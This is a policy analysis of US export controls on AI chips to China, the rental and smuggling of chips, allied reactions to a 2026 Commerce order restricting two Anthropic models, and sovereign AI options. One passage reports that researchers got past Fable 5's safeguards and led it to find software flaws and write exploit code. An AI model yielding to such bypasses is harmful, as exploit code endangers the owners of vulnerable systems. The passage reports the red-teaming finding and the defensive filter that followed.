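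In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by replacing its test for link speed with one for "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Without the density test, a buyer could combine many small chips that each fall below the TPP limit. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever its density, and lighter controls began at 2,400 for most chips, or at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

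In 2023, BIS also extended its licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries. In December 2024, it restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools, and put 140 companies and organizations on the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The stated aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips.

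In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that China would use the chip in supercomputers. In July it let sales resume. Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology, and that the approval was part of a deal on Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. But Beijing then restricted imports of the H20, so sales did not recover.

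The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and attaches these main conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
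- Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States.
- The buyer must control who uses them remotely.

The testing requirement also brings in money, because chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 percent tariff. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) links this tariff to the payment Trump had announced. The government probably collects the money as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

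BIS said it was adjusting its policy to protect the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, the same reason it gives for the controls. Under the January rule, BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 for use in China than in Singapore.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

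For years Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS released its rule on these rentals on 16 November 2026 (WilmerHale says 15 November), and it took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

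Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 2,000 H200s and rents 400 each to two companies from Shanghai. BIS counts the two companies' chips together, and 800 H200s at 15,832 TPP each come to about 12.7 million TPP, so whoever supplies the chips needs a licence. Moving half of the chips to a second site would not avoid the licence requirement if the two sites work as one system, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Renting to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one would not avoid it either, according to Holland & Knight.

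BIS treats a data center that will not or cannot identify its customers as over the limit. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, but has not explained how. It exempts chips used only to rank or recommend content and products, which could help companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

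The threshold, equal to about 750 H100s, is low for a rule about training frontier models. Epoch AI says such training takes tens of thousands of chips, and that 750 are more suited to running or adapting a finished model. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as H100s. A threshold set for the largest American training runs would have missed that cluster, which had about 32 million TPP, almost three times the limit.

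BIS also added a licence requirement for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that dealers will divert them. American companies there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

The new rule does not cover data centers in the United States. BIS regulates exports, and a chip that an American cloud company installs in Virginia has not been exported, even if a customer in Beijing rents it. As Bhandari points out, BIS has few tools to restrict this remote access.

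### Denial or dependence

The controls are based on the premise that withholding chips from China preserves the American lead in AI. Nvidia and some officials argue that selling China somewhat older chips would preserve it better.

| Question | The case for denial | The case for sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much does compute matter? | Frontier AI rewards scale, so every chip withheld helps | Chips a generation or two old will not close the gap |
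| Can China replace American chips? | Not in sufficient numbers before about 2030 | Sooner, if Huawei has the Chinese market to itself |
| What keeps China dependent? | Nothing, because Beijing wants to make its own chips anyway | Nvidia's software, which developers are reluctant to leave |
| What does the United States gain? | Time | Revenue for research, and influence over China's developers |

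In June 2026, David Feith, a former Trump administration official at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued for denying China advanced chips because training larger models and running more experiments requires vast amounts of advanced computing power. He wrote that Nvidia's best chips were already five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

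The H200 was not obsolete when Trump approved its sale. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known AI clusters relied mainly on chips of its generation, according to the Institute for Progress (2025). The institute's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That is more computing power than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

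Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the sales in January, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American chip makers out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

Investors apparently expected BIS's November rule to hurt Chinese AI now and to help the Chinese chip industry later. The day after its release, shares in SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, rose by as much as 9 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by 6.5 and 6.8 percent.

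The case for selling chips to China also depends on Chinese companies being free to buy them, and in 2026 Beijing often stopped them. Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent got about 10,000 each (Goel, 2026, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chip makers.

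H200s can be shipped to Hong Kong under both governments' rules, because Washington treats the city as part of China for export licences and it is outside the mainland's customs border. By November about 600,000 of the chips were being held there until they were permitted to enter the mainland. Few of them can run in the city, which is short of data centers and power. At 700 watts each, all 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

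Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them, but Nvidia has not explained why.

Nvidia's sales to China are also unlikely to slow Huawei's chip production much for now, because a shortage of memory limits production more than demand does. The sales could still reduce Huawei's profits and keep developers on Nvidia's software. They would affect Huawei's output more from about 2028, when Epoch AI expects China's memory supply to have grown.

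Bhandari describes a third option, letting Chinese companies rent American chips but not own them. Unlike with chips located in China, Washington could see what the companies were doing, American cloud companies would keep the business, and the government could threaten to cut off access. The November rule partly rules out this option abroad, though BIS can still license the rentals it wants to allow.

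### How much compute China gets

Researchers usually convert different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power, or "H100-equivalents".

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20s that China imported before the April 2025 ban | About 220,000 | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
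| H200s that the January rule could allow | Up to 1 million | Institute for Progress |
| H200s at ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 | About 20,000 | Goel |

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, but Huawei's will supply less than 4 percent as much compute. Feith, citing the Institute for Progress, puts the figure at 1 to 2 percent of American output. Both estimates reflect a memory bottleneck, which matters more than the difference between them. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's compute output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This is the clearest evidence that the controls have worked, and it applies to the controls on memory and chipmaking machines rather than those on finished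 AI chips.

Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz, gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. One of its methods starts from indictments and press reports alleging the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts doubtful claims and allows for undiscovered cases. The other uses the number of dealers in China and the volumes they sell. If that figure is right, China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute, and would have had about 6 percent without smuggling.

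The range is wide because the estimate depends on the share of smuggled chips that investigators find. For example, 100,000 confirmed smuggled chips would imply a total of 400,000 if investigators usually found one in four, or a million if they found one in ten. Official trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

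Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. While the H20 ban was in force, from April to July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China. This supports the case for legal sales, but only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips.

The second-largest case in Epoch AI's list, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, remains an allegation. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The suspicion is that the other 50,000 went to China, though they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, which is different from shipping them the chips.

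The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it directly in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted this, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. As of 1 December, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

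Renting may already provide more compute than smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected rented chips abroad to make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and almost a third a year later, with smuggled chips at 7 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's compute. Adding 60 percent would make rented chips about 38 percent of the new total, which is fairly close to IFP's forecast.

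### What Chinese laboratories train on

Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but most still train them on Nvidia's, according to Goel. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed. DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its V5 model in 2027, which will be a good test of whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for the most demanding work.

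Several leading Chinese laboratories may have trained on chips that BIS will not license to China at all. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell generation for their latest models. The claim rests on a single social media post, and even if it is right, the companies could have rented the chips legally rather than smuggled them. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in overseas data centers.

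### Whether the controls widened the model gap

The available figures cannot show how the controls have affected the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it does not include the gap before them. American laboratories also have far more money than Chinese ones, which would probably give them a lead even without controls.

Beijing's behavior suggests that the chip shortage is hurting Chinese laboratories. Chinese regulators want companies to buy domestic chips, yet in August they let in small batches of H200s so that the leading laboratories could keep training advanced models. They would have had little reason to do so if Huawei's chips were good enough and plentiful.

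Since 2023, Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that scarce compute and capital have pushed Chinese companies toward efficient models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines. The controls may therefore have made some Chinese products cheaper and more competitive abroad. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the controls with those that the United States and its allies imposed on the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc's technological progress but did not stop it.

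The evidence fits a delay of months in China's AI progress better than it fits a decisive US lead or a failure of the controls. The effect should be clearer by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power per chip to grow to about 17 times in 2027, and the November rule targets the main legal way around the controls. If US models still lead Chinese models by an average of seven months after that, compute matters less than the case for denying it to China assumes.

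### Strategy or trade bargaining

Trade bargaining explains the timing of several decisions better than a judgment about chips does. Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, about six weeks after he and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year as part of that truce. Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip when sales resumed in July 2025. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing.

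In December 2024, China openly responded to the Biden administration's chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban under the truce. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The trade explanation does not easily account for the November rule, which BIS released three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the leaders' understandings. Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling (republished in bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier, amid scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former chief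 executive. Officials were already drafting a rule in August, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026), so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than why it was proposed.

Splits within the administration explain the rule better than bargaining with China does. The Treasury and the National Security Council pushed it through, while Trump helped get Huang, an opponent of strict controls, reinstated at Nvidia a week after the rule's release. Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before he meets Xi, so the rule could have been a bargaining move, but it is hard to see what he asked for in return. Chips did not come up in his opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

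The H200 approval also looks odd as a concession, since Beijing then kept most of the chips out. The 25 percent payment and Nvidia's lobbying explain it at least as well. Trade bargaining explains the pauses and approvals of 2025 much better than it explains the tightening of 2026, and it does not explain Biden's controls at all.

According to CNA, Trump has since suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them. That would bring back the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

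### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department, or at least to write them into law.

| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over access to chips through the cloud |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China |
| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce track where exported AI chips end up |
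| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chip makers |

The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of the doubt about whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule. A future administration could still withdraw the rule, as Trump's did with Biden's Diffusion Rule. A law requiring Congress to review licences would be harder to undo, and would have complicated the H200 sales. Bills that do not pass both chambers by 3 January 2027 expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

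## Trusted partners, dependence and withheld access

The licence requirements that keep the best chips out of China can also keep American technology from friendly countries. The Commerce Department used them to do this twice in 2026, first for two AI models and then for chips going to Singapore. Both cases test what a government can count on when American officials call it a "trusted partner".

"Trusted partner" has no single meaning. In the Pax Silica Declaration, governments say only that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the AI stack. The White House also has a "trusted partner" program that gives companies the newest models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies that want to join are confused about how the program works. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October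 that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks, through Project Glasswing.

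Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

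Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", with which BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules leave free. He relied on two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- BIS regulations allow a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

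Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers both uses new. BIS had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. The risk from Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

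Lutnick cited national security but gave no details in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a response to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allied defenders an ability that a Chinese company already offered.

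In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and promised to tell the government about malicious activity. Officials also had to act quickly because, by Anthropic's account, the model without its safeguards is better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. That is a good reason for the government to have the power to stop a release at short notice, but not to treat Japanese and Russian banks alike.

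On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the order's licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed that the partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an American power company could therefore regain access before the French government did. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* quotes his letter, in which the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" the decision if circumstances change. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign Glasswing partners.

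OpenAI also released its next model first to a small group of companies whose names the government had seen. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

### How allies answered

The order did not distinguish allies from anyone else. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries the order covered despite their intelligence ties with Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

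G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that "tech sovereignty was never abstract". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw it as an example of the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

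French President Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light, Newsday (2026) reports. According to Ukraine's Channel 24, which cites the Financial Times, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, argued that democracies should have free access to frontier AI to protect their critical infrastructure.

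The Gulf response was more about procedure. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2 July 2026).

A White House official replied that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Trump was blunter, telling Axios, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot." G7 governments discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would guarantee them access to cutting-edge US AI models, though one person involved said the partners could be countries or companies. On 17 June Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.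 Conner's question about foreign governments was still open four months later.

The EU kept cooperating with the US despite the order. The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in late June, while the licence requirement was still in force. On 1 July Regnier said the EU hoped to get Mythos 5 through talks with Anthropic and was using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and use American technology where possible, but would "build around" whatever they could not use. Cohere has a commercial interest in that outcome because it sells an alternative to American models.

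### Singapore as a test

Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day the Commerce Department included it among the five countries newly subject to licence requirements for advanced chips.

The American fear that dealers in Singapore divert chips to China has some basis. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only about 1 percent of the company's chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained on 17 November that most of the chips sold through Singapore go straight to other countries without entering it. This is normal for a trading hub, but it makes the chips' final destination harder to trace. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and American officials inspected one of its sites in June 2025 but did not restrict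 the company until 17 months later.

Singapore responded by offering more checks. Its trade and digital ministries promised on 17 November to look for ways "to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. Wong said that when chips enter local data centers, the government knows "exactly how they are deployed". He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its police and customs can investigate false declarations, and have done so since February 2025, but a company that breaks an American rule does not necessarily break Singaporean law.

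The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* reports a complaint by Singapore's home ministry that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations. The ministry was especially concerned with its investigation into Super Micro, an American server maker with an office in the city.

Because the rule exempts American companies, "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. The June order similarly distinguished between people by nationality. By early December, Nvidia and other suppliers had reportedly paused or reduced shipments to Singapore while they studied the rule, though the government said those reports were unconfirmed (The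 Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*).

The United Arab Emirates got better terms in the same rule. According to Legal 500, BIS reviews most applications for chips going there with a presumption of approval. "Trusted" has a definite legal meaning for the buyers that BIS has already approved, who need no licence. But the UAE is neither a democracy nor a treaty ally. It earned its position through a negotiated deal, large investments and the removal of Huawei equipment from G42's data centers, which counted for more than Singapore's signatures on two declarations.

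BIS can also add more countries to the licence list, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Degrees of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Governments use the term for projects that give them very different amounts of control. The June order and the November rule are useful tests of that control, because each project would have held up better under one than under the other.

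Owning data centers is the most common project and gives the least protection against withheld access. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company, runs what it calls "a sovereign AI platform that serves Singapore only", with 4 megawatts installed and 2 more planned. It will now need American licences to get the remaining chips. BIS also keeps some control over installed chips, because an owner must get permission before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A government that owns its data centers but uses an American company's model over the internet would still have lost access to that model in June, like everyone else.

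An open-weight model running in those data centers would have kept working after the June order, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Chatham House notes that users of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama can still depend on the developer. The developer may stop publishing new versions, and a model that isn't updated loses its value within a year or two. The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so countries that use them to become less dependent on Washington usually end up relying to some extent on China.

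A country that trains its own model doesn't need a foreign developer, and the cost depends on how good the model must be. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has raised about $2 billion and built a model six months behind the frontier. A middle-sized economy could afford that, though it might struggle to find as many experienced engineers.

Developing frontier AI is much more expensive. France's Mistral, Europe's strongest AI developer, was in talks in June to raise €3 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about a month.

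No middle-sized economy can control the whole AI supply chain. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated chokepoints in every layer, from minerals and energy to talent. The strategies of South Korea, Britain and the EU nevertheless generally aim to build every layer at home, according to Cambridge's Bennett School (2026).

| Degree | Who could still interrupt it | Rough cost | Within reach of a middle-sized economy? |
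| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owning data centers | Washington, by refusing new chips or cutting off models | $300–360 million for 6 megawatts | Yes |
| Running open-weight models at home | Washington, by refusing new chips; the developer, by ending releases | The model is free, the chips are not | Yes |
| Training a model at home | Washington, by refusing new chips | About $2 billion for one six months behind; nearly $10 billion a quarter at the frontier | Yes for the first, no for the second |
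| Controlling the whole chain | Nobody | No good estimate | No |

The data center figure is scaled down from a 2025 estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a 1-gigawatt site costs $50–60 billion. Small sites probably cost more per megawatt. Every attainable degree of independence still requires imported chips, and the best ones come from an American company.

The US argues that its partners would waste time pursuing digital sovereignty. Jacob Helberg of the State Department wants them to build fast rather than regulate first. By that reasoning, a government that pays for a weaker domestic model, or writes rules to protect local suppliers, gives up growth for control it will never fully have. The cost figures give this argument some weight. But if Washington can switch off American models within hours, a health service that runs entirely on them depends on the kind of "hostage chain" that Helberg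 warned about with China.

### Pooling effort and using both suppliers

ThinkTankWeekly's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a summary of a Chatham House paper, lists four options for governments that accept they cannot own the whole supply chain: specialize in one part of it, align with one superpower, pool resources with similar countries, or combine suppliers. The Netherlands has specialized through ASML. Chatham House describes the UAE as having aligned with the US "from a position of strength", thanks to its cheap energy and ample capital.

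Pooling is more affordable than it looks. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so matching it would cost about $40 billion a year. Ten countries could each contribute $4 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of annual output for an economy the size of Canada's. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep a real choice.

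The politics are harder, because the partners would have to agree on who hosts the data centers, whose companies build the model and who may use it first. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that a third stack works only if the members buy to common standards, and that Washington could see it as a security challenge and offer individual members better deals to break it up. Even among close partners in Europe, Bertuzzi found governments far from united on how much to spend. The group would also need hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, so it would need to keep Washington's goodwill until it finished.

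Using both American and Chinese suppliers is cheaper and already common. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, and developers' use of Chinese models rose after the June order. But a government that hedges this way has little reason to expect China to be more generous than the United States. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* quotes a Chinese academic who called EU tech sovereignty an "illusion" and urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers while Trump is in office.

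Washington's main objection to countries working with both sides is that technology leaks. Their companies, engineers and data centers serve both, so Chinese developers can rent American chips there or buy them from a dealer. Megaspeed is an example, if the allegations against it are true. The State Department has responded to this risk by demanding that partners stay out of competing initiatives, and G42 by breaking with Huawei.

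Hedging governments can reply that chips can also leak from countries firmly on the American side, and through American companies, as Singapore's complaint about Super Micro suggests. They can add that inspections and customer checks address leaks directly, whatever the country's other loyalties, and that a ministry running a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers gives China no American technology. These replies are good for software but weaker for chips, because inspections did not establish where Megaspeed's missing processors went.

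Allies could also point out that working exclusively with the US brought them no better treatment in June. The order covered Japan, which has stayed out of China's group, on the same terms as any country that later joined it. Partners have a reason to keep a second supplier if they may lose access regardless of what they do.

Brookings recommends a more modest course, "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies layer by layer, buys from more than one supplier, and requires software that can switch between models. The EU used GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos 5, which shows that a substitute can be ready within weeks. But both models are American, so the same official in Washington could have withheld the substitute too.

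## The China argument in decisions at home

Lutnick relied partly on the risk from China when he restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. In domestic policy, however, officials have mostly used competition with China as a reason to remove limits on AI. They may sincerely believe this argument even if it has not changed any of their decisions. To judge whether it affected a decision, it helps to ask what the government would probably have done if China had not been a rival.

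### Decisions that officials tied to China

Trump would almost certainly have repealed Biden's AI order even without the China argument. Republicans promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and they did not mention China in that passage. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The alarm in Washington over DeepSeek came a week later.

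In November 2025 Trump wrote that without a single federal standard for AI, China would "easily catch us in the AI race", and a month later he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty, and they have asked Congress for one on data privacy too, where China matters much less. The China argument also persuaded few senators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a tax bill. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who takes the Chinese threat very seriously, opposed that ban. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

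Data centers and power projects would probably have gotten faster permits even without the China argument, though perhaps less federal land. Congress created a quicker federal review for large infrastructure projects in 2015, before the AI boom. In his last week in office, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites for data centers, and Trump declared an energy emergency on the first day of his second term. Companies building data centers would have needed the electricity no matter who their foreign competitors were.

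Support for open-weight models depends on the China argument more than the other decisions do. Without it, American companies would still have been free to publish such models, because Biden's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting them in July 2024. In the Action Plan, the White House went further and encouraged open models because of their "geostrategic value", which matters only if another country's models might become the standard instead, as DeepSeek had just shown was possible. Some support would have existed anyway, because Vice President JD Vance already liked open models as a check on the large technology companies.

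Rivalry with China explains why the US armed forces are adopting AI urgently and why they want some of their new weapons, but not why they use AI at all. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known early AI program, in 2017 to analyze drone video from the war against the Islamic State. Its 2023 Replicator program, for thousands of cheap drones, was explicitly meant to counter the size of China's forces. The chatbots on GenAI.mil do office work that any military would want to do faster, even without a rival.

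On 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from, and added, "China's not doing it." His remarks changed no rule. The White House left copyright out of the plan, and federal courts decide whether such training is lawful. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the White House four months earlier, writing that the race would be "effectively over" if only Chinese developers had free use of the data. Authors and publishers had been suing OpenAI since 2023, so the company would have wanted legal protection for such training even without Chinese competition.

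The administration has also declined to adopt measures that the China argument supports when they conflicted with its other aims. It left immigration out of the Action Plan and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The evidence suggests that the China argument mostly gave officials another reason for policies they already favored, with open-weight models and some weapons programs as the main exceptions.

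### The argument against slowing down

Competition with China may matter more for a decision the government has not made, which is to slow the development of more capable models. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. If the United States slows down, China will not.
2. China would then catch up or pass the United States.
3. That outcome is worse than the risk of going fast.

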